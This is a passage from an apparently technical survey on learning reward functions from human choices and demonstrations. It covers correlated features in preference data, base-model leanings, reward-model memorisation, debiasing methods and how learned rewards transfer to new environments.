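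The case is weaker when people bring their own values, because there is no known answer to check their choices against. Telling people to consider only immediate outcomes might also remove something they care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their choices, sometimes against their own judgement, because they believed they were training an AI system and wanted to teach it certain norms. They conclude that human feedback is better understood as a survey measurement than as an observation of stable preferences.

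Researchers could test whether the wording of a question measures people's values or shapes their answers by asking people both questions about matters on which they have their own views, then fitting each set of answers with the matching model. If the two learned rewards agreed, the wording would probably have changed only how people expressed their values. If they disagreed, at least one question would have led people to report something other than their values. The choices alone could not show which question did so, because behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors in acting on them.

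## Correlated features and what the base model brings

Neural reward models use features of the text to score answers that nobody has compared. A limited dataset often cannot show which of these features people care about, because some of them usually occur together. Training still gives each feature some weight, which depends partly on which features happened to coincide in the sample and partly on the base model.

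### Features that go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat learning from comparisons as a problem of cause and effect. The prompt and the two answers correspond to the treatment in a drug trial, and the person's choice corresponds to the outcome. Predicting choices between new answers requires that a limited set of features accounts for everything in the text that affects people's choices, and that every combination of those features can occur in the data. In practice, some combinations are very rare. For instance, few answers are both complete and short, because complete answers tend to be long.

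Suppose people care about truthfulness and about how well an answer follows instructions. If the differences between two answers on these features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two features favor different answers in 50% of pairs when ρ = 0, about 14% when ρ = 0.9, and none when ρ = 1. In all other pairs, one answer is better on both features, so anyone who values both and chooses without error picks it. Only the conflicting pairs show which feature matters more to such a person. For example, one answer might lead by 2 points on truthfulness and trail by 1 on instruction-following. Someone who weights the two equally prefers that answer (½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5), while someone who gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following ¾ prefers the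 other (¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25). If people choose noisily, the other pairs also carry some information about the weights, but not much when the features are strongly correlated.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, where each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled every pair of answers by a fixed rule, ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following, so they knew the true reward. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the two features, and fitted a reward model to the text and labels of each set.

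| Correlation in training | Share of conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rises, accuracy falls by less than two points on pairs like the training pairs, but by almost seven on conflicting pairs. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out data from the same source would therefore see little sign of the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, which by the formula means that 28% of pairs conflict, so ordinary datasets are affected too.

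The same rule produced the labels in all four training sets, so the drop in accuracy comes entirely from the choice of answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this failure is statistical, since unlimited data would reveal the weights as long as some conflicting pairs remain.

### When people judge answers to their own prompts

In many datasets, the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. A person's traits can then affect both which answers they see and how they choose between them. Statisticians call this confounding. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model fitted to their choices may reward jargon in every answer to a medical question, including answers to worried patients.

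To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, whose contributors either wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness, or wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness. An augmented version adds synthetic labels, so that every pair of answers has a verdict on both objectives. They gave each reward model the objective that applied to each choice, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the objective. They compared a standard network, a network with a separate output for each objective, and a third that also has a penalty for internal features that reveal the objective.

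| Training pairs in which prompt and objective match | Standard network | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The table shows accuracy on mismatched prompts, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. When the training data contain no such pairs, all three designs do little better than guessing. On matching prompts, the standard network's accuracy rises from 60.9% to 64.1% as the confounding gets worse, so a conventional test would show an improvement. The special designs help only while some mismatched pairs remain, and they require data on each person's objective, which real datasets seldom record. Assigning prompts to judges at random would remove the confounding, but people may be worse at judging questions they would never ask.

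### How the starting model fills the gap

When the training data don't determine a weight, its final value depends on the weights at the start of training. Suppose two features are always equal in the training pairs, and the reward fits best when their weights add up to 2. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 then fit as well as weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Because the features never differ, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at 1 and 0 therefore end at 1.5 and 0.5, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones.

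The two rewards agree on every training pair. But if an answer gains a point on the first feature and loses a point on the second, its score rises by 1 under one reward and falls by 1 under the other. Adding a few pairs that separate the features would reduce the influence of the starting point, though a small dataset might not remove it.

A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, whose internal features reflect the text it learned from. Two developers who use the same comparisons could therefore get different rewards if they start from different base models.

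### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues looked for such differences in ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers used 54 versions of a question asking for the best or worst thing ever in one word, and recorded how each reward model ranked nouns from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

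For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered medium. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family that ranked the words higher would be above one from the other family about 61% of the time.

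The preference is relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words in both families. The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based reward models included five communion words on average and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, with five moral categories, gave less clear results. Llama-based reward models ranked authority words higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. A high score in both cases suggests a general preference for the word as an answer rather than approval of what it stands for.

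The agency and communion pattern was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, in both the original pretrained versions and those trained to follow instructions. They also computed the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, which is proportional to the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. To stop very rare words from dominating, they multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Of more than 85,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they examined, and the gap generally grew with model size.

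The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one collection, or about 77,000 from another.

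With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Larger datasets left smaller gaps, and closing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. This fits the example with two weights, in which the starting point matters less as the data become more informative.

A third reward model, built on Qwen 2.5 3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from the other two after training on the largest dataset, which had 100,000 comparisons.

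There was also a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues point out that this team's method, which is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, may also preserve its leanings. Ordinary training on as many comparisons might therefore close the gap. In their own experiments, Christian and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, and adjusting all the weights might give a different result.

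The base model can influence the final policy in two ways. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same family of base models, the policy starts with that family's leanings and the reward can strengthen them.

### What a test on single words can show

With one-word answers, researchers can score the whole vocabulary and find the highest-scoring answer without relying on a sample. The controlled experiments used identical comparisons, so differences in people's choices cannot explain the gap between the resulting rewards.

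The test provides much less evidence about ordinary answers. People who rate chatbots rarely compare single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so their comparisons probably constrain these scores only weakly. Two reward models could rank "Freedom" and "Love" differently but give the same ranking to two pieces of advice for someone who has been offered a job far from an ailing parent. The test's 54 prompts are also all versions of one question. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which an automated search for high-scoring answers of two or nine tokens found similar patterns. They call this preliminary evidence that the results extend to longer text.

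The study compares reward models with one another, not with people. If two reward models learned from the same choices and rank the words differently, at least one misrepresents the people who chose, but the test cannot show which. To find out, researchers could ask people to choose between full answers that stress independence and full answers that stress relationships, then check which reward model predicts their choices better.

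### What reward models memorise

Reward models can also pick up details of how a dataset was made. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studied this in two datasets in which people mostly wrote their own prompts. In PRISM, about 1,400 people made 57,900 comparisons, and the first prompt in each conversation went to several of 21 language models. In the part of Community Alignment used in the study, about 770 people made 137,000 comparisons, and a single language model wrote all the answers.

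For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, each on a different subset of the data. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. *Counterfactual memorisation* is the average probability that the models trained on a comparison give to the person's choice, minus the average from the models that weren't trained on it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, memorisation is 0.5. A value near zero means that the models predict the choice about equally well, or equally badly, without having seen the comparison.

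The researchers then predicted these probabilities from features of each comparison and measured how much each group of features contributed to the prediction.

| Group of features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
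| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Traits of the person choosing | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

In PRISM, the strongest influence on the reward models was which language model wrote the answer. Their inputs didn't include this information, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models predicted choices well when people preferred an answer from a generally popular model, but much worse when people preferred one from an unpopular model, unless the comparison was in the training data. A model's identity is a useful clue, since people's average ratings of the 21 models closely matched the reward models' ratings. However, it is misleading when a weaker model writes the better answer, and its meaning depends on which models the dataset includes.

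Length and complexity contributed about twice as much on held-out comparisons as on familiar ones. On held-out comparisons, the reward models tended to favour longer answers and answers that complied with a request. They had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a shorter answer or a refusal.

On the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. The dataset's creators recruited nearly all of them in a second wave, meant to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found that they did not differ from the other participants in their command of English or their topics, and concluded that the reward models were memorising an artefact of recruitment.

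Another explanation is that people with less schooling have somewhat different preferences and that the dataset contained too few of them, about one user in seven. The second wave consisted almost entirely of people with less schooling, so the effects of education and recruitment are nearly as hard to separate as those of two perfectly correlated features. A developer would want to remove the difference if it is an artefact of recruitment, but should learn more about this group if the dataset neglected it.

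Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. They trained their reward models for three passes through the data, although accuracy was best after one, so the models probably memorised more than carefully trained ones would. In PRISM, they trained the models to produce larger reward gaps where people's preferences were stronger, which helps explain why strength of preference mattered so much there. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter base model gave similar results.

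### What debiasing assumes

Researchers have proposed many ways to remove unwanted influences from a reward. All of them need some basis for deciding which influences are unwanted, and the comparisons alone often don't provide one.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to increase their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. People and reward models then compared the versions. On average, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

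To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added one of the features to answers that people had rejected, then trained the models on the new pairs with the rewritten answer still marked as the loser. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because people judged only 100 pairs per feature, but they show the risk of treating a feature as a fault before checking what people think of it.

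Other methods train on ties. The developer creates two answers that differ only in an unwanted feature and labels them equally good, which pushes the reward gap between them towards zero. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model list the qualities that should matter and rewrite answers to vary them. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that bullet points, for example, don't raise the reward unless the content is relevant. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the most useful ties from a fixed pool. Ties supply the missing information about correlated features efficiently, but that information comes from a developer or a language model, and nobody has asked the people whose preferences the reward is supposed to represent whether they are indifferent.

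Some methods instead change a finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights of its last layer to reduce the influence of chosen attributes such as length, confidence and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds internal units that correlate strongly with five known features and replaces their activity with a typical value. Both need a list chosen in advance, which is unlikely to include a preference for agency over communion. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates descriptions of possible biases automatically, then adds them to rejected answers for further training. This could find influences that nobody had thought of. But a good reward model should respond to many features of an answer, so someone still has to decide which influences are biases and which are legitimate.

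Removing a feature can also remove something people value. Suppose people care only about quality, quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect reward would then have the same correlation with length, even though length has no effect on it. Making the scores uncorrelated with length means subtracting 0.6 points per unit of length. The corrected reward would then always give the shorter of two equally good answers a higher score.

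*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves when a method can isolate the features that should count. One theorem assumes that the developer can measure the unwanted feature, and the method keeps the information that is statistically independent of it. If that feature is length, the method would probably lose completeness too, because complete answers tend to be longer.

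The other theorem uses differences between the people who choose, so nobody has to name the unwanted feature. It assumes that everyone cares about all the legitimate features and that no illegitimate feature influences everyone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by everyone would be indistinguishable from a real preference. The reverse problem seems at least as serious. If only some people care whether a recipe follows religious dietary rules, the method would treat their concern as a bias, because it counts only shared values as legitimate.

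Their experiments tested only cases where the developer can measure the unwanted feature. In one, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers, then changed how often it appeared with the correct answer in the test. The method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. When they linked favourable product reviews to colour and unfavourable ones to size, the lowest accuracies were 60% and 31%.

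Artificial correlations like these can be much stronger than natural ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a flattering opening to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If these additions are independent, the answer with the opening is preferred in 94% of the pairs where only one answer has it, compared with 65.5% for list formatting in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample. The paper also finds that standard reward models penalised longer answers to mathematics problems, the opposite of the usual bias, so a fixed correction for length could worsen the bias there.

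Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect the data. A developer could generate answers that differ in one chosen feature, ask people to compare them, and record the reasons they give. People would then decide whether the feature matters, and the data would contain more of the conflicting pairs that reveal its weight. This requires language models that can vary one feature without changing the others, and the developer still has to think of which features to vary.

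## Using a learned reward in a new environment

A reward that fits people's choices may describe what they want, or only what they do in one setting. The difference shows when the setting changes. If someone carries tea slowly because the floor is slippery, drying the floor should make them walk faster, but it shouldn't change how much they mind a spill. Ng and Russell argued for learning rewards partly because they saw the reward as a more transferable description of a task than the policy. Transfer, or using a reward learned in one environment to train a policy in another, is therefore a natural test of whether the reward describes what people want.

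### A reward that only records behaviour

A reward can fit perfectly in one environment while recording only behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as a reward. For a noisily rational demonstrator, this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same.

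In the tea robot example, with a discount of 0.9, the demonstrator walks slowly on 88% of trips. The log reward is −0.13 for setting off slowly, −2.13 for hurrying, and 0 for the second half of the slow walk, where there is only one action. Walking slowly scores 2 more than hurrying, as it does under the true reward. Suppose someone dries the floor, so that hurrying never spills the tea. Under the true reward, hurrying is now worth 10 and walking slowly is worth 9. The log reward doesn't depend on spills, so walking slowly still scores 2 more under it, and a robot trained on it loses 1 point of true reward per trip.

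This loss is the *transfer error*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for new dynamics P as

V(R*, π*) − V(R*, π̂),

where R* is the true reward, π* is the best policy for R* under P, π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward under P, and V is the true return. They add a bonus for random actions to the return, which makes the best policy unique. A reward transfers to a set of dynamics with error ε if the loss is at most ε under all of them.

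### The same average, opposite advice

Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0.4 under either of two rewards, or a risky action that succeeds half the time in training. One reward gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the other gives 0 for success and 1 for failure. The risky action averages 0.5 under both, so it scores higher than the safe action under both. In a new environment, the risky action succeeds 90% of the time. It now averages 0.9 under the reward for success but only 0.1 under the reward for failure, so a policy trained there on the reward for failure takes the safe action. If people want success, that policy has a transfer error of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

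Swapping the rewards for success and failure is a successor redistribution, which is harmless until the odds change. Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Take any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, and pick any number for each state and action whose consequences differ between them. Some redistribution of the true reward fits the training environment perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in the new one. The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. In the example, if x is the reward for success, y the reward for failure and L the number picked, the equations are

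0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

They have a solution for every L, because two different sets of probabilities are never proportional to each other. For L = 100, x is about 125 and y is about −124.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward goes right and an agent maximizing the second goes left.

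They also proved that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can be as far apart as a STARC distance allows. The proof allows rewards of any size, so the result may not prevent transfer between nearly identical environments when rewards are limited. If the risky action's chance of success rose from 50% to 51%, its average reward could fall to 0.1 only with extreme rewards, such as −19.5 for success and 20.5 for failure. If both rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the average could not fall below 0.49, and the risky action would still be best.

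The theorem applies only if the reward depends on the next state and the data would be the same for rewards that differ only by successor redistribution. Demonstrations meet the second condition, but comparisons of clips don't.

Potential shaping can cause a similar problem when the discount changes. Suppose an algorithm gives the tea robot's halfway point a potential of 100. The slow walk then earns 90 for its first step and −90 for its second. At the training discount, its value is 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9, matching its value under the true reward. At a discount of 0.95, its value is 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5, so the robot hurries, which is worth 7. Walking slowly is now worth 9.5 under the true reward, so the transfer error is 2.5. Skalse and Abate proved that no method that leaves potential shaping undetermined can guarantee the best policy under a different discount, except in environments where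 actions don't affect what happens next.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If a reward cannot depend on the next state, successor redistribution is impossible. In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine proposed a well-known method that learns a reward based only on the current state, along with a separate shaping term, and keeps only the reward for use under new dynamics.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state does not always remove the ambiguity. In the example with the risky action, success and failure could be separate states, each with its own reward. Swapping the two rewards would still leave the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. The swap is now a case of potential shaping, with a potential of 1 for the success state and −1 for the failure state. These potentials average to zero for the risky action in training, where it succeeds half the time, but not when it succeeds 90% of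 the time. A second risky action in the training environment, with a different chance of success, would have removed the ambiguity. So a state-only reward transfers reliably only if the demonstrator's options lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also be wrong. Someone may dislike hurrying regardless of what happens to the tea. A state-only reward can't represent that dislike, so the learning method has to attribute the person's behavior to something else, such as a dislike of arriving early.

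### Learning from two environments

Demonstrations in a second environment can show which parts of a learned reward fit only the first. Suppose the same person demonstrates when the risky action succeeds 50% of the time and again when it succeeds 90% of the time. If the safe action's reward is known to be 0.4, how often the person chooses the risky action reveals its average reward in each environment, here 0.5 and 0.9. Only a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives both averages. If the risky action could also cause an accident, two environments would give two equations for three unknown rewards, so a third environment would be needed.

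For rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state, two environments can be enough, regardless of the number of states. The remaining difficulty is potential shaping. When a reward can depend on the next state, shaping adds the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, which is harmless under any dynamics with the same discount. A reward that cannot depend on the next state can include only the average potential of the next state under the training dynamics, and that average is wrong once the dynamics change.

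Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues worked out when a second environment removes this ambiguity. With |S| states, noisily rational demonstrations in one environment leave |S| independent changes to the reward open. Adding a constant to every reward is always among them. Two environments leave nothing else open if and only if

rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1,

where P₀ and P₁ are matrices that average a potential over the next states in each environment, and E is a matrix that copies each state's potential to all of its actions. If this rank condition holds, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant, which is harmless in tasks that never end. The learned reward then transfers exactly to any dynamics. With one environment and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer to all nearby dynamics is impossible.

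Two environments can look very different and still fail the test. Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and the next state is 0 with probability 75% in one environment and 25% in the other, whatever the demonstrators do. Their behaviour therefore cannot show which state they prefer.

These results also assume that the demonstrator wants the same thing in every environment. A driver may care more about keeping their distance from other cars in the rain than in dry weather. Unless the reward can depend on the weather, learning from demonstrations in both conditions will produce a compromise that doesn't match what the driver wants in either.

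### When the fit is only approximate

The rank condition assumes that the demonstrator's policy is known exactly, but real demonstrations only provide an estimate of it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much this matters by slightly changing the two-state example. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Actions still have no effect in the environment where the next state is 0 with probability 75%. In the other environment, one action in state 0 now raises the probability of staying there from 25% to 25% + b. The rank condition then holds for every b above zero.

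Suppose the learning algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward fits the environment without consequences perfectly, and the other one almost perfectly if b is small. With b = 0.01, the demonstrator avoids the harmful action 50.2% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 49.8%. It would take tens of thousands of observed choices to tell the two rewards apart.

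The mistake becomes costly in a new environment where the agent can move from state 0 to state 1 and then stays in state 1 permanently. A policy trained on the true reward leaves state 0 with a probability of 79% at each step, but a policy trained on the reversed reward does so with a probability of only 4%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a transfer error of about 4.81, out of a best possible return of about 16.2. (The figure matches these dynamics. The formula printed in their paper makes state 0 the temporary one instead, which would give an error of only about 1.)

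They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each environment leaves a space of possible changes to the reward open, and *principal angles* extend the idea of an angle between two lines to such spaces. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant. The next one, θ, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If the demonstrator's behaviour in both environments is within δ of the best possible under the learned reward, the transfer error under any dynamics is at most

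δ / [c × sin²(θ/2)],

where c is a constant that depends on the problem. Each environment confines the learned reward to a narrow band around the true one, give or take the changes it cannot detect. When two bands cross at a small angle, their overlap stretches a long way from the true reward. The bound is about 66 times as large at an angle of 10 degrees as at 90 degrees, and about 6,600 times as large at 1 degree.

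The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness, one factor in it is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

However, the angle did predict the pattern of results in their experiment. They simulated experts in two grid environments, each with wind from a different direction, and tested the learned reward with wind from a third direction and with no wind but rearranged controls. When the wind was weak, the two training environments were nearly the same and the reward transferred poorly. Stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer in both tests.

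Learning a reward from a single environment can also work if the new environment is similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved an error bound that grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and with the greatest possible distance between two candidate rewards. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result on small changes, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that are limited in size and do not depend on the next state, and their guarantee allows some error.

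The effect of errors in a learned reward also depends on how an algorithm uses it. The obvious procedure estimates the reward in the old environment and then trains a policy on it in the new one, so mistakes in the estimate carry over. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the equations for both environments together. They proved that this removes the leading effect of errors from the old environment, and a simulation of sepsis treatment supported their comparison of the two approaches. Their method still cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack.

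### Choosing where to demonstrate

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, it makes sense to choose the pairs deliberately. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learning algorithm selects which of a fixed set of environments the expert should demonstrate in next.

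Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then measures how much the best policy in each environment would change if the reward changed. An environment is informative if its best policy is sensitive to aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. The algorithm requests a demonstration in the most informative environment, updates its estimate and repeats.

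After this warm-up, the bound on the worst transfer error across the set falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. For an algorithm that keeps cycling through the environments, the equivalent bound gets worse as the number of environments grows, because the algorithm may use most of its demonstrations where there is little left to learn.

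The guarantee has an extra term for environments outside the set. This term measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on features of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations do not reduce it. For example, if walls block the way to a certain room in every training maze, no demonstration can show how much the expert wants to reach that room. The error could then be large in a new maze where the door to the room is open.

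Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each training set had ten environments, which differed from one another either by about the same amount or by uneven amounts. After 100 demonstrations by simulated experts, they measured the worst transfer error across 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Worst error, evenly different training set | Worst error, unevenly different training set |
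|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through all environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Variety mattered most when the environments differed from one another by similar amounts. Letting the algorithm choose environments added little in that case, because none was much more informative than the others. It helped more when the differences were uneven, and the algorithm then mostly chose environments that were either similar to many others or unlike all the rest.

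In the last two rows, rewards learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a policy that copied the expert's actions, so a reward does not necessarily transfer better than the behaviour it was learned from. A reward can contain arbitrary features that did no harm in training but can cause bad behaviour when the reward is optimised under new dynamics.

The largest saving came in a set of 100 mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The guarantee doesn't apply to this version. The version with a warm-up caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward.

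These experiments use near-ideal conditions. The experts are simulated, the algorithm knows how noisy their behaviour is, and the environments are small enough for exact calculation. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantees to experts who depart from the assumed model, but with an additional error proportional to the size of the departure.

### What economists can predict without knowing the payoffs

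Economists have a similar problem when they predict how people or firms would respond to a new policy. They call such a prediction a counterfactual. Choices alone don't determine the payoffs, and *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that they don't determine the discount factor either. To get a unique answer, economists often add a normalisation, such as setting a firm's payoff from staying out of a market to zero.

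*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, who found that a normalisation is harmless for counterfactuals that add a known amount to payoffs, but causes large biases for those that change the dynamics or the discount factor. The bias can reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

In the tea robot example, suppose someone gives the demonstrator 3 extra points for hurrying. Hurrying was worse by 2 and is now better by 1, so the share of hurried trips rises from 12% to 73%. Every reward that fits the original behaviour, including the log reward, predicts this rise. Drying the floor instead would also make hurrying better by 1 under the true reward, but the log reward predicts no change in behaviour.

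Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, developed a general way to tell which counterfactuals the data can determine, including some that change people's options. Their central point is that the data may determine a prediction even if they do not determine the payoffs. But when several firms respond to one another, the data may not determine even the effect of adding a known amount to payoffs.

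A prediction that changes with the normalisation is less trustworthy. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) proves that, for some true payoffs, the data cannot determine such a prediction. A single number reported with confidence may then come from an arbitrary normalisation that the analyst chose for convenience.

Economists can also replace the normalisation with a weaker assumption and accept a range of answers. In the example with the risky action, the rewards for success and failure must add up to 1. If the analyst assumes only that success is at least as good as failure, the reward for success is at least 0.5, and the risky action averages at least 0.5 when it succeeds 90% of the time. The analyst can then recommend it over the safe action without knowing the exact rewards. The assumption is easy to defend here, but it comes from the analyst, not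 the demonstrations.

The same approach would suit claims about learned rewards. A developer can ask whether all the rewards that fit the data agree about a particular new situation, instead of asking whether a reward represents people's values in general.

### What counts as a new environment for a language model?

When a chatbot answers a single question, the episode ends with the answer, so there are no dynamics to change. An unfamiliar prompt is a new starting state, and how accurately the reward model scores the answers depends on coverage and the features it has learned. Successor redistribution is also less of a concern, because reward models usually learn from comparisons, which can reveal it.

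Dynamics matter when a language model acts over several steps. In a conversation, the dynamics are how the user responds to each message. For an agent that operates a computer, they are how files, websites and programs respond to each command. A different group of users, a redesigned website or a move from a test server to a live one can change the dynamics while the instructions stay the same.

The effect on the reward then depends on what people saw when they chose. If they compared full records of what happened, they could judge the outcomes directly. If they compared only proposed commands, they had to judge each one by the consequences they expected, so their choices would describe its long-run value in the environment they had in mind. Long-run values do not rule out successor redistribution, so the negative result on transfer applies to this kind of data.

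Suppose an agent can delete a folder immediately or check every file first. On a test server with backups, immediate deletion saves time and is worth 1 point more than checking. People who compare the two commands prefer immediate deletion, and the reward model learns this preference. On a live server without backups, immediate deletion also destroys an important file one time in ten, which loses 50 points. Immediate deletion is now worth 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4 points relative to checking. A reward model that scores only the text of the command still scores immediate deletion 1 point higher, so the resulting policy deletes the folder without checking and has a transfer error of 4.

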